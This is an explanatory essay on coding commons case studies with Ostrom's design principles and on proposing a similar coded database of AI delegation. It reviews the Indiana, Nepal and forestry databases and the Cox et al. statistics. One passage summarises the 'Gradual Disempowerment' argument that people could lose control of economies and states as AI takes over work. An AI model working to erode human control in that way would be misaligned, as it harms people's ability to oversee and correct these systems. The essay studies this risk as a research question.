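# Coding many cases of AI delegation with the methods of commons research

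## Commons, design principles and case coding

Commons researchers study how people look after shared resources such as fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation canals. From the 1980s onwards, they turned written case studies into tables of comparable values, led by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University. They used the tables to look for institutions that lasting commons had and failed ones lacked. Many people and organisations now hand work to AI systems, under rules that range from checking every output to none at all. Researchers might be able to use the method that tested institutions across hundreds of commons to test which of these rules keep people in control of the work they hand to AI.

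### What a common-pool resource is

In the Taos Valley of New Mexico, farmers water their fields from community-run ditches called acequias. The water is a common-pool resource, which means that one person's use leaves less for others and that it is hard to keep users out. Water that one farmer lets onto her land does not reach the neighbour downstream, and a ditch that runs past many fields is hard to close off. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) distinguished such resources from public goods like weather forecasts, which also reach everybody but which no listener uses up. The definition does not depend on who owns the resource, which can be a government, a private owner, a community or no one.

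Each farmer gains from an extra hour of water but leaves less for everyone downstream. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that users in this position will ruin what they share, and many readers concluded that a government had to step in. The Taos farmers have their own rules, which Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás describe in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). When water is plentiful, the acequias divide it by the amount of land each member owns, and members must contribute to upkeep in the same proportion. When water is scarce, they divide it so that everybody gets enough to survive. Farmers water one section of land before they move on to the next, so neighbours can see who is drawing water and monitoring takes little effort. Acequias take disputes with one another to court, and they still share water on the basis of agreements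 more than a century old.

Ostrom's own group found that Hardin's prediction that users will not cooperate held up well where users did not know one another, could not communicate effectively and so could not develop agreements or penalties. This matters for AI because people who send AI-made work into the same inbox, market or website are often strangers.

### The eight design principles

Ostrom first expected to find particular rules that went with success. Over several years of coding cases, she and her colleagues recorded 27 rules about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may take, when and where, but the rules that went with success differed from site to site. So, she recounts, she looked instead for broader regularities among the systems that had lasted. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she called eight of these regularities "design principles". The name confused readers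 because the fishers and irrigators had not worked from any such list, and she later wondered whether she should have chosen another.

In the vocabulary of the field, "appropriation" means taking from the resource and "provision" means contributing to its upkeep. The principles, with glosses that stay close to the wording of 1990, are:

1. **Clearly defined boundaries.** It is clear which people or households have the right to take from the resource, and where the resource itself begins and ends.
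2. **Congruence between appropriation and provision rules and local conditions.** The rules on taking suit the place, and what people get is in proportion to the labour, material or money they put in.
3. **Collective-choice arrangements.** Most people whom the day-to-day rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. **Monitoring.** Monitors who are users themselves, or who answer to the users, check the resource and the behaviour of those who take from it.
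5. **Graduated sanctions.** Rule-breakers are likely to face penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, from other users or from officials who answer to them.
6. **Conflict-resolution mechanisms.** Users and officials can quickly reach a cheap, local place to settle disputes.
7. **Minimal recognition of rights to organize.** Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to devise their own institutions.
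8. **Nested enterprises.** Where the resource belongs to a larger system, people organise all of these activities in several layers.

The first, second and fourth principles each contain two conditions, and a case can meet one without the other. Cox and colleagues therefore split each of these in two before testing the list against 77 cases. The other five kept their numbers, for a total of eleven principles. Principle 1A concerns the boundary around the users, and 1B the boundary around the resource. Principle 2A concerns the fit between rules and local conditions, and 2B the proportion between what people take and what they put in. Principle 4A concerns the presence of monitors, and 4B their accountability to the users.

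The wording of the principles varies between sources. In the Nobel lecture, 4A means that accountable people monitor the users, and 4B means that accountable people monitor the resource. If a canal's only guard works for a distant ministry and watches both the water and the farmers, the canal meets 4A and fails 4B under the 2010 wording, but fails both under the lecture's. SESMAD, a later database of environmental cases, follows the lecture in its entry *CBNRM design principles*. A table in the journal *Ecology and Society*, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, also changes principle 7 by adding the condition that users have long-term tenure rights. A village that runs its own forest on a yearly permit could meet the 1990 version of that principle but fail the table's version. Anyone comparing results across databases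 has to check which version the coders used.

### Coding a case

Coding turns a text or record about a case into fixed values on defined variables. Here is a short invented passage of the kind a coder might meet in an ethnography:

> Forty households draw water from the village canal. Their names are listed on a board at the sluice, and nobody else may open a gate. The households elect a water guard each spring and can dismiss him at any meeting. The district office writes all the watering rules. The households have asked for a say in them, and the office has refused.

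Four of the eleven principles, in the 2010 wording, give four variables:

| Variable | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. User boundaries are clear | 1 | The board lists the households, and nobody else may open a gate |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | 0 | The office makes the rules and refuses the households a say |
| 4B. Monitors answer to the users | 1 | The households elect the guard and can dismiss him |
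| 5. Sanctions are graduated | missing | The passage contains nothing about penalties |

Cox and colleagues entered 1 where a study gave evidence that a principle was present, entered 0 where it gave positive evidence that the principle was absent, and left the field blank where the author had not discussed the principle or had been too ambiguous. Blanks are hard to get right because coders are tempted to enter 0 when a study doesn't mention a principle. A village may well have escalating warnings and fines that the ethnographer did not think worth mentioning. If the coder enters 0 and the village's canal is thriving, the case counts against graduated sanctions even though nobody observed that they were absent.

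The 0 for principle 3 takes some judgement too. The households choose their guard, which is a kind of collective choice, and another coder might have given them credit for it. Researchers settle such questions in a codebook, the document that defines each variable, its permitted values and the evidence required for each value.

A codebook also has to separate the written rules (rules in form) from what people do and enforce (rules in use). Cox and colleagues describe a study of three forest communities in Maharashtra, India. All three had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the community that succeeded in managing its forest applied them strictly. A coder working from the written rules would have given all three the same value and missed the difference in enforcement.

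### AI delegation and the trouble with single cases

Published definitions of delegation to AI tend to come from people who want it done well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines "intelligent delegation" as a sequence of decisions about who does which task that also includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, clear roles and boundaries, and a way to establish trust. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which starts from contract law, a human delegator passes duties to an AI agent (a system that can act on someone's behalf) and limits the handover with a condition, an expiry date or a requirement that several people approve. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, distinguishes delegation from tool use and counts any implicit delegation as a violation.

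These definitions are too demanding for comparing cases. Suppose a small firm's AI system began answering customers' complaints without anyone discussing it. If the definition of delegation requires clear boundaries, the sample excludes this firm and others like it, and researchers can't test whether clear boundaries make a difference. A wider definition avoids this problem. AI delegation takes place when a person or group hands a task or decision to an AI system and leaves it some room to choose how to carry it out, whether or not anybody wrote down the terms. Clear boundaries, limits and accountability then become variables, and coders can record each as present, absent or missing.

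Close study of one such firm gives depth that a database lacks, but the findings are hard to generalise. *Knowledge and Questions After 15 Years of Research* (Stern, Dietz and colleagues, 2002) attributes this difficulty to each case having its own history and context. It cites Shui Yan Tang's comparison of irrigation systems, which found that differences among users went with poorer performance where a government agency ran the system, but not where the community did. A researcher who had visited only one divided village on an agency-run canal might have blamed the division alone. Researchers needed a set of cases that varied in both respects to see that the effect depended on who ran the system.

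Large data sets are limited too, because researchers can only compare what somebody measured in every case. One irrigation study that Stern and colleagues mention measured social difference by the number of villages where irrigators lived, which captures distance better than it captures class or wealth.

AI gives us a further reason to distrust the single case, at least when the case is one person and one system. Suppose everyone who submits to a scientific journal drafts their papers with AI systems. Each author reads and corrects every draft, can switch the system off, and could truthfully say she is in control. Yet submissions multiply, the reviewers cannot keep up, and the journal begins to accept papers that nobody has read with care. No author chose that, and no author can reverse it by changing her own habits. The reviewers' time is much like the water in the ditch, because an hour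 spent on one paper is lost to the others and it is hard to turn authors away from a journal open to all. A count across the whole journal could measure this loss, which interviews with individual authors would miss.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out a wider form of this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human labour and thought, and that people could lose influence over all three as AI takes over more of the work. They argue this can happen even while each AI system follows its instructions.

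Their argument is theoretical and has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that the mechanisms behind such scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A table of journals, firms and software projects could show whether, on a smaller scale, individuals keep control in practice while the group loses it, and under which rules this happens. It could not settle a dispute about whole civilisations.

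### Existing attempts

A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards found no coded database that applies Ostrom's principles to AI delegation. The search did not cover the wider web or news, so one may exist.

The nearest match is a taxonomy in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). It covers ten types of institution through which people hold AI resources in common, including data trusts, shared public computing and collaborations that release open models, and lists the principles on which each type is strong. It lists data cooperatives, for example, as strong on matching contributions to benefits, collective choice and recognised rights to organise. A separate grid rates, on a four-point scale, how far institutions have developed each principle for each kind of resource, and graduated sanctions are among the weakest. Garrido-Merchán calls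 the grid "a map, not a measurement", which seems right. The ten entries are types rather than dated cases, and the ratings rest on Garrido-Merchán's reading of the literature. The table also has no column for success or failure, so researchers could not use it to test whether a principle goes with a good outcome. Finally, the taxonomy concerns who governs the data and machines rather than how people delegate decisions to AI, and a group that shares those resources well may still delegate carelessly.

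Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, comes closer to coding in the strict sense. Ruan took 64 yes-or-no functions from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what any society needs, and checked public evidence for each in OpenClaw, an ecosystem of AI agents that act across the internet. At most 19 per cent of the functions were present, with a range of 17 to 30 per cent under different assumptions. Ruan preferred this scheme to Ostrom's but applied it to only one ecosystem, so there is no other score to compare the result with.

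Other work offers only theory or proposals. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies the eight principles to AI, interpreting them as forces that restrain destructive competition within a group. *HAIF* proposes that every team keep a register of what it delegates, how much autonomy it allows, its reasons, and the results. These registers would be very good data for coders if teams kept and shared them.

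*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that what works in human institutions may not work for autonomous AI agents. It proposes seven principles of its own, treats them as hypotheses for experiments, and introduces a scientific journal for AI agents that puts five of them into practice. The warning also applies to Ostrom's principles. A farmer fined for taking water out of turn remembers the fine and has to face her neighbours. When a group penalises a person for what an AI system did, the penalty changes the system's behaviour only if that person then changes its instructions, its permissions or how its work is checked. This may not happen reliably, and coders could look for it in actual cases.

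## The Indiana database and the irrigation and forest surveys that followed

By the 1980s, anthropologists, historians, engineers and political scientists had written many case studies of villages that ran their own fisheries, pastures or canals, but they used the vocabulary of their own disciplines and mostly hadn't read work from the others. In the middle of that decade, a committee of the United States National Research Council brought these disciplines together to look for variables that their cases had in common. At Indiana University, Elinor Ostrom, Edella Schlager and Shui Yan Tang followed up the committee's work by coding such studies into what became the Common Pool Resources (CPR) database. Two later projects, one on irrigation in Nepal and one on forests around the world, adapted the database's questions and sent people into the field.

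### Building the Indiana database

The team needed questions that applied to both a fishing ground and a rice canal, so it took them from the Institutional Analysis and Development framework, which Ostrom and her colleagues had first worked out for public services in American cities. The framework treats any setting as a situation in which people hold positions, choose among actions with limited information and control, and gain or lose from the results. Physical conditions, the community and the rules in use shape that situation from outside.

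The team coded rules in the most detail. The rules in the case studies varied so much that the team sorted them into seven types, according to the part of the situation they affect. The right-hand column below gives invented examples for a village canal.

| Type of rule | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | How people enter or leave a position | Only landowners may become members |
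| Position | Which positions exist and how many people hold each | There are two water guards |
| Choice | What someone in a position must, may or must not do | A member may open her gate on Tuesdays |
| Information | Who tells what to whom | The guards post the week's water use |
| Scope | Which outcomes people may affect | Nobody may use the water outside the valley |
| Aggregation | How individual decisions become a joint one | A new schedule needs a majority |
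| Payoff | Who gets the benefits and bears the costs | Members owe a day's digging for each field |

Ostrom, Agrawal and colleagues (1989) set out the questions in a coding manual for inshore fisheries, small and medium-sized irrigation systems, communal forests and grazing lands. The manual took more than two years to finish. In *Mapping Ostrom's common-pool resource systems coding handbook to the coupled infrastructure systems*, Bernstein, Mancha-Cisneros and colleagues (2019) counted 358 pages, 11 forms and 455 questions in the manual. Ratajczyk and colleagues (2016), in the supplement to *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons*, reported about 600 variables in the database. There may be more variables than questions because one question can fill several fields.

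Bernstein and colleagues also sorted the questions by subject. They placed 136 under public infrastructure, which includes shared rules as well as physical works, 100 under the users and only 38 under the resource itself. A coder could therefore record much more about a village's fishing rules than about its fish. They also concluded that the manual needed new or revised questions on several subjects, including technological change. Anyone who used the manual to code AI delegation would need questions on technological change from the start, because a supplier can replace an AI system while the group's rules stay the same.

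The harder job was finding case studies that could answer the questions, since authors from different disciplines had recorded few of the same things. The team read and screened more than 500 studies. It kept those that covered who the actors were, what strategies they followed, what condition the resource was in and which rules people used. A study that described the rules of a fishery beautifully and left out the state of the fish was no use. At the end the team had a common set of variables for 44 subgroups of fishers, whom Schlager analysed, and 47 irrigation systems, which Tang analysed. (Bernstein and colleagues mention more than a thousand case studies behind the manual. They may be counting everything the project identified, where 500 counts what the team read.)

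Losses on this scale are normal. Pagdee, Kim and Daugherty went through more than 100 articles to get 31 cases of forest management, and Thomas Rudel went through nearly 1,200 studies to get 268 cases of change in tropical forest cover.

The public copy of the CPR database is now in the SES (social-ecological systems) Library at Arizona State University. Ratajczyk and colleagues list 87 cases in their inventory but mention 86 in the accompanying text. They don't explain the difference, and neither number matches the 91 groups and systems that Schlager and Tang analysed. One fishery can contain several subgroups of fishers, so a count of places would be lower than a count of groups. The library is small mainly because most of the literature failed the screen before coding began.

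The screen also affects what the cases can show. Only long, thorough studies could answer enough of the questions to pass, and researchers would probably rather spend a year in a village with an ingenious water schedule than in one where little happens. So we can't use the database to estimate what share of the world's canals do well. It is better suited to comparing different kinds of canal, as long as authors wrote up each kind with similar care.

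### From particular rules to general principles

Tang compared irrigation systems that farmers ran with systems that government agencies ran. Of 25 farmer-run systems, 18 (72 per cent) performed well. Ostrom later reported that 7 of 12 agency-run systems, or 40 per cent, performed well, but 7 of 12 is 58 per cent, so at least one of her numbers must be wrong. The gap between farmers and agencies could be 32 percentage points or 14, and with so few cases a 14-point gap could easily be due to chance. Tang also found that water supplies depended heavily on whether people followed the rules.

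None of Schlager's 44 groups of fishers worked under government management. Eleven had no organisation, and the other 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a place and how. Across the whole project, every self-organised system had rules about who could use the resource and how to share the harvest, and its users watched for rule-breakers and punished them locally. None used the "grim trigger", a punishment common in game theory, in which a single breach ends cooperation for good.

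The coding also gave the field a better vocabulary for property. Schlager and Ostrom used the cases to distinguish five rights: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others, and to sell or lease any of these rights. A fishing village can hold the first four for centuries without being able to sell or lease them, although many scholars had assumed that people who could not sell a resource had no property rights in it.

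During a sabbatical at Bielefeld in Germany in 1988, Ostrom gave up looking for specific rules that went with success. The sites varied, and she also had too few cases to compare combinations of rules. The team's 27 boundary rules and 112 choice rules make 3,024 possible pairs, and she had about 90 cases, so most pairs probably never appeared. Stern and colleagues describe this as a standing difficulty in the field, where models have many quantities to estimate from few observations.

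General principles avoid the difficulty by pooling cases. Suppose one village lets only residents fish, a second only members of a cooperative, and a third only people who have inherited a place. A researcher looking for specific rules has three different rules with one case each. Under design principle 1A, all three count as clear boundaries around the users, so the researcher has three cases of the same thing.

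Pooling has drawbacks, though. A village that learns it needs clear boundaries still doesn't know which ones to draw, and coders need more judgement to decide whether a rule satisfies a principle than to copy the rule down. The CPR database also underlies the design principles, according to the SES Library's *Resources* page, so researchers needed other cases to test them.

Anyone coding AI delegation would have to make the same choice. A software team might require two people to approve any code an AI system writes, a newspaper might have an editor check every quotation, and a clinic might review one AI-drafted letter in twenty. These arrangements have little in common when compared rule by rule. All three could be coded as monitoring, but recording only whether monitoring exists would hide the difference between checking everything and checking one item in twenty.

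### Nepal: returning to fill the gaps

Ostrom visited Nepal in 1988 and found a large number of written studies of irrigation systems, many of them built and maintained by farmers. She, Ganesh Shivakoti and Paul Benjamin revised the CPR manual for irrigation and coded the studies. As before, the original authors had left out many of the variables. This time, colleagues made several trips to the canals in the studies, where they filled in missing data and checked what the authors had written. They also added new systems. The result was the Nepal Irrigation Institutions and Systems database.

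In 1998 Wai Fung Lam used it to repeat the comparison between farmers' and agencies' systems with better data. He measured the physical condition of each system, the amount of water that reached farmers at the tail end in different seasons, and the productivity of the land. The second measure is particularly useful because a canal can be well kept at its head while the last farmers on it get no water. Lam controlled for environmental differences so that an agency would not look worse just because it worked in a more difficult valley. The farmers' systems did significantly better on all three measures. They varied a good deal, but few did as badly as the agencies' systems.

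Ostrom attributes the result to the farmers talking to one another, at annual meetings and informally, which lets them make their own agreements, appoint monitors and penalise people who break the rules. Her colleagues later confirmed the result on an enlarged set of 229 systems. By 2016, Ratajczyk and colleagues had listed 274 systems.

Lam's comparison is stronger than Tang's because he could apply the same three measures to every system, while Tang depended on whatever earlier researchers had chosen to report. But a survey only finds canals that still exist. Farmers may abandon a canal they can't maintain, while an agency can keep a poor one on its books for decades. If farmers often abandon failing canals, their average looks better than it should, and controlling for the environment would not correct this bias.

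### Forests: one protocol in many countries

In 1992 Marilyn Hoskins, who headed a forestry programme at the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, asked Ostrom's group to develop methods for comparing how people govern forests in different countries. Ecologists and social scientists spent two years developing and reviewing ten research protocols. The International Forestry Resources and Institutions (IFRI) programme then built its database from its own fieldwork. At each site a team measures trees, shrubs and ground cover in a random sample of plots, and records who uses the forest, how they organise and how they govern it. By the end of 2009 the programme had centres in eleven countries, including Bolivia, Kenya, Nepal and the United States, and was setting up two more, in Ethiopia and China.

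Average trunk width depends heavily on rainfall, soil and altitude, so raw measurements can't be used to compare outcomes in a wet forest and a dry one. The programme therefore asks the forester or ecologist who has just supervised the measuring to rate the forest on a five-point scale from very sparse to very abundant.

Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom (2005) used these ratings to study 178 groups of forest users. They found a strong correlation between the amount of monitoring and how dense the forester judged the forest to be. The correlation held when they controlled for whether the users had a formal organisation, how heavily they depended on the forest and how much social capital (roughly, trust and ties within the group) they had.

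Tanya Hayes (2006) used the same programme's data to test whether legal protection affected forest density. She compared 76 protected government-owned forests with 87 other forests, some public, some private and some communal, and found no statistically significant difference.

Together, these two results are a good argument for coding rules in use. Protected status, a rule in form, was not by itself associated with denser forest, but monitoring, which is something people do, was. A company's written AI policy resembles protected status, while how often staff open and check the system's output resembles monitoring. If the forest results carry over to AI delegation, a database that recorded only written policies could miss the variable that matters.

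It is less clear that monitoring caused the denser forests. Users with a fine forest have more to lose, so they may guard it more closely. Later studies by Eric Coleman and Brian Steed found that users with harvesting rights were more likely to watch for illegal use, which suggests that a stake in a forest does encourage people to guard it. The forester who rates the trees has also just worked at the site and may know how well the users look after it, which could influence the rating. The programme intends its teams to follow forests over the long term, and repeated visits could show whether monitoring increased before or after a forest recovered. Other studies of these forests examine several outcomes at once, such as carbon and local livelihoods.

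Ratajczyk and colleagues' inventory gives the size of the three databases in 2016, and how much of each was open to outsiders:

| Database | Where the data came from | Cases | Variables | Publicly available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pool Resources | Other scholars' case studies | 87 | About 600 | Cases and codebook |
| Nepal irrigation | Case studies, then field visits | 274 | Over 600 | Neither cases nor codebook |
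| IFRI forests | Field teams with common protocols | 233 | Over 600 | Manual and forms, but no cases |

### Why these databases are hard to build

Some thirty years of work by a large network of researchers produced only three databases of a few hundred cases at most. Poteete and Ostrom (2004), in *In pursuit of comparable concepts and data about collective action*, attribute this to inconsistent concepts and a shortage of comparable data. Researchers disagree about who should be acting together, how to tell whether they have succeeded, how to distinguish forms of collective action, and how to measure what might explain it.

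The choice of unit changes the results. Gibson, Williams and Ostrom counted user groups, and Hayes counted forests. Suppose three groups share one forest. If a researcher counts groups, she counts the same trees three times, and the sample looks larger than it is. If she counts forests, she has to merge three sets of rules into one, although only one of the groups may monitor closely. AI delegation has the same problem when two departments of a firm use one AI system under different rules.

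Success is as hard to define as the unit. A canal that delivers plenty of water to the five families at its head might score well on total harvest but badly at its tail end. Lam had data on both, so he could report both. A coder who must give "success" a single value has to decide which families count, and two coders may decide differently.

Poteete and Ostrom (2005) point out in *Bridging the Qualitative-Quantitative Divide* that in-depth research is good at untangling causes but so expensive that few projects collect enough cases to generalise from. They compare three ways of getting more. One or a few researchers can do a large field study themselves, a team can code existing studies, as for the Indiana database, or a network of researchers can share the fieldwork, as in the forestry programme. The Nepal project began with existing studies and then added fieldwork. Poteete and Ostrom had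 taken part in both case studies and large comparisons and valued both, but they used the word "struggling" in the subtitle of their later paper, *Fifteen Years of Empirical Research on Collective Action in Natural Resource Management* (2008).

Field teams also need permission from each village and, where the state owns the forest, from officials too. To measure change, they need permission again for a return visit, perhaps years later, when the people who first agreed may have left.

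Long projects need teams that last, even when they involve no fieldwork. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the 455 existing questions into the categories of a newer framework, without doing fieldwork or coding new cases, and the process still stretched over two years. Nine researchers met for four hours a month over three semesters and moved paper strips around a whiteboard. If one of them objected to where a question had gone, they set it aside and later took it to two of the framework's creators. They relied on detailed meeting notes to remember the reasons for their decisions. If a team breaks up without such notes, nobody can fully interpret the coded data it leaves behind.

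### Coding from texts or collecting in the field

Coding from texts saves the cost of travel, but researchers spend a good deal of time on studies that turn out to be unusable. The Indiana team read more than five studies for every case it kept. Each field visit is expensive, as were the two years of work on the forest protocols, but nearly every visit should produce a usable case because the team knows in advance what it has to find out.

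Missing data is the biggest weakness of texts as a source. If an author never mentioned whether water reached the last field in the dry season, coders can't find out by rereading. The gaps are also unlikely to be random, because authors write about what strikes them, and a dramatic punishment is more striking than a mild warning that worked. A field team can ask about what it needs to know. It will still have some blanks, since a farmer may not want to name water thieves to a visitor, but it can record that it asked and got no answer.

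Fieldwork also makes cases easier to compare. Ratajczyk and colleagues call the analysis of data that others gathered for their own purposes "inherently subjective", because coders must translate each author's terms and measures into their own. With a common protocol, teams in Bolivia and Kenya ask the same questions from the start. However, according to Bernstein and colleagues, only the original Indiana questions suit studies across different kinds of resource. Researchers therefore can't compare forests with canals just by merging the forest and Nepal databases.

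Coding texts lets researchers study institutions that no longer exist, which a field survey cannot do at any budget. CommonsDB, a database at Utrecht University, includes guilds and water boards, with some data from as far back as the eighth century. Ratajczyk and colleagues report about 1,000 cases and 100 variables, so it has many more cases than the Indiana database but contains much less information about each. Old records can also preserve failures that a survey of surviving canals would miss.

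For AI delegation, this advantage could matter within months rather than centuries. A firm may drop an AI system after a bad quarter, or its supplier may replace the model, before a field team can study the arrangement. Policies, incident reports and change logs may be all that is left. But public documents will have the same gaps as the old ethnographies, and probably worse ones, because companies that publish their rules have little reason to report how often staff ignore them.

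The Nepal project is the best model to copy. Researchers could first code the public documents about each arrangement, then visit the people involved to fill in missing values and check a sample of the rest. This would cost much less than full fieldwork at every site. Some groups would refuse, and those that agreed might well have the tidiest arrangements. Coders should therefore mark whether each value came from a document or a visit, and analysts should check whether the groups that let researchers in had better outcomes than those that refused before attributing good outcomes to the rules.

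## Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás: 77 cases coded one principle at a time

Researchers could not test Ostrom's principles on the Indiana cases she had drawn them from, but by 2010 they had published plenty of newer work. Cox and colleagues, also at Indiana University, looked for studies published after *Governing the Commons*. They searched academic databases, journals and the Indiana group's own library on the commons, then followed references from one study to the next. They scored 91 studies for how well they supported the principles overall. They also coded 77 cases from the more detailed studies for success and for each of the eleven principles.

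### Scores for 91 studies

Two people scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), with 3 for an even mix of evidence for and against the principles. When the two disagreed, the team kept the lower score. The mean was 3.73, slightly below "moderately supportive".

| Type of study | Studies | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed studies of one or more cases | 46 | 3.85 |
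| Statistical analyses of many cases | 8 | 3.50 |
| Syntheses of findings from several cases | 28 | 4.04 |
| Abstract arguments | 9 | 2.33 |

The abstract arguments scored much lower than the rest. When Cox and colleagues left them out, the differences among the other three types were small enough to be due to chance. They concluded that much of the criticism of the principles was abstract rather than empirical.

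That seems right as a description, but an abstract study's score reflects whether its author favours the principles, while a case study's score reflects the evidence in it. Some of the criticism was also empirical. Several studies found that influences the principles leave out, such as nearby markets, affect how a commons fares. A village might satisfy all eleven principles and still lose its forest once a new road makes the timber worth selling. Cox and colleagues agreed that the list is incomplete.

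The mean also depends on how the team chose and scored the studies. *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas 2009), an earlier version of the work, covered 112 studies and had a mean of 4.01. The team had double-coded only some of the studies by then. The change in the set of studies and the rule of keeping the lower score may both have contributed to the later fall in the mean.

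### Coding success and the principles

A case covered one or more communities in a particular area managing a single resource or a few closely related ones. If a study described the same community in two periods with important changes in between, the coders could enter each period as a separate case. For example, a village that had looked after its forest for generations and then struggled with new timber markets could count once as a success and once as a failure.

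Coders entered 1 for success if the author reported successful long-term environmental management, and 0 if the author reported a clear failure in collective action and management. They left the field blank if the author was ambiguous or reported conflicting outcomes. These definitions are not quite opposites, because success is about the environment and failure is about collective action and management. If a village's forest committee collapses but the trees recover because most of the young people have moved to the city, two coders could reasonably enter different values. Leaving out the ambiguous cases also probably makes the principles look more strongly related to success than they are across all commons, because it compares only clear successes with clear failures.

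For each principle, coders entered a 1, a 0 or a blank, and if their reading conflicted with the statements of the study's author, they followed the author. The team did not double-code the main variables for every case, because many authors had gone through the principles one by one and stated which were present. The coders discussed ambiguous cases, but Cox and colleagues do not report how often the coders agreed.

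### The results

Because most cases had blanks, Cox and colleagues tested each principle separately, using only the cases with a value for both that principle and success. "With" and "without" in the table refer to the principle.

| Principle | Successes with | Successes without | Failures with | Failures without | Cases | P | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear user boundaries | 31 | 2 | 8 | 22 | 63 | <0.0001 | 0.69 |
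| 1B. Clear resource boundaries | 22 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 42 | 0.049 | 0.31 |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 0.002 | 0.63 |
| 2B. Benefits match contributions | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 22 | 0.0002 | 0.82 |
| 3. Users can help change the rules | 20 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 49 | 0.001 | 0.47 |
| 4A. Monitors are present | 32 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 63 | <0.0001 | 0.59 |
| 4B. Monitors answer to users | 27 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 38 | <0.0001 | 0.79 |
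| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 36 | 0.019 | 0.40 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 26 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 42 | 0.010 | 0.43 |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 51 | 0.032 | 0.31 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 27 | 4 | 13 | 7 | 51 | 0.065 | 0.26 |

P and phi for 2A and 2B are recalculated from the counts because the published values do not match them. The journal's table lists a phi of 0.737 for 2A and 0.632 for 2B. The counts for 2A give 0.632, so that value may have been entered one row too low. The other nine phi values match their counts.

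### Phi and Fisher's test, worked by hand

Cox and colleagues illustrate principle 4B, that monitors answer to the users, with a study by Gautam and Shivakoti of two forests in Nepal. At Jylachitti, the users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. At Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards and the users had no part in supervising them. Overuse was becoming a problem at Dhulikhel by the end of the study.

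Across the 38 cases with usable values, 27 of the 28 with accountable monitors succeeded, against 2 of the 10 without. Phi turns this contrast into a single number. It is 0 if success is equally common with and without the principle, and 1 if every case with the principle succeeds and every case without it fails. To calculate it, multiply the two counts that fit the principle (successes with it and failures without it) and subtract the product of the two that don't. Then divide by the square root of the product of the four totals, which here are 29 successes, 9 failures, 28 cases with accountable monitors and 10 without:

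phi = (27 × 8 − 2 × 1) / √(29 × 9 × 28 × 10) = 214 / 270.3 = 0.79

Phi measures the strength of a pattern, but a strong pattern can appear by luck in a small sample. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of getting a pattern at least this strong by luck. It works as if each of the 38 outcomes were written on a card, and the cards were shuffled and ten dealt into a pile marked "no accountable monitors". On average, two or three of the nine failures would land in that pile, but in the real data eight did. A shuffle would put eight or more there only about once in 128,000 tries, so luck is a very poor explanation.

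This calculation is a one-sided test because it counts only results that favour the principle at least as much as the actual result does. Recalculating the published P values suggests that they are one-sided too. A two-sided test also counts equally unlikely results in the other direction, so it is safer when a principle might do harm. It raises P for 1B (clear resource boundaries) from 0.049 to 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

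### How much the results can support

If none of the principles had anything to do with success, there would still be a 43 per cent chance that at least one of eleven independent tests came out below 0.05. A simple correction is to divide the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0045. Six principles pass this cut-off: clear user boundaries, both parts of principle 2, collective choice and both parts of principle 4. Clear resource boundaries, graduated sanctions, conflict resolution, the right to organise and nested enterprises do not. They may still matter, because a correction this strict can easily miss a modest effect in 36 to 51 cases.

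The correction doesn't account for related cases. Fisher's test assumes that the cases are independent, but the 77 cases came from at most 46 studies, so some studies supplied more than one. Cases drawn from two periods in one village's history, for example, have a lot in common.

Cox and colleagues also divided the number of cases that fit each principle by the number that did not, and called a ratio between 2 and 5 moderate support. Nested enterprises just qualified, with 34 cases against 17. But most of those 51 cases were successes and most had nested enterprises, so many would have fitted the principle by chance. If nesting and success were unrelated, the same totals would give an expected ratio of about 1.3. Phi is a better guide because it allows for these chance matches.

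Blanks make it hard to compare the principles with one another. With 77 cases and eleven principles, the team could have had 847 usable pairs of values, but it had 487. The test of 2B used 22 cases and the test of 1A used 63. Accountable monitors have a higher phi than monitors in general, but the difference could come from which cases had enough information for each test. The published coding rules also do not settle whether a case with no monitors should count as 0 or blank on 4B.

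The Dhulikhel forest shows another problem with testing one principle at a time. Besides paying the guards, the municipality banned all harvesting, although villagers had traditionally gathered fallen twigs for firewood and leaf litter for animal bedding. So the rules did not suit local needs, and the guards did not answer to the users. Separate tests count the forest's overuse as evidence for both principles, and neither test can show which mattered more. Baggio, Barnett and Perez-Ibara (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, later studied how the principles work in combination. Causation can also run in the other direction, as when villagers hire guards because their forest is already in poor condition.

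Changes in the coding affected some principles much more than others. In the 2009 working paper, Cox and colleagues counted 44 cases that supported the conflict resolution principle and 2 that contradicted it. In the 2010 article, the counts were 32 and 10. For graduated sanctions, they went from 40 and 8 to 25 and 11, while the ratio for clear user boundaries barely changed. Some of the weaker results depend so much on how the team selected and coded its cases that their exact order deserves little weight.

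The same author often reports both the institutions and the success. Someone who has watched a canal work well for a year may look harder for good rules there, and may describe a loose understanding among neighbours as a clear boundary. Careful coding can't remove this bias, because the coders relied on that author's account of both.

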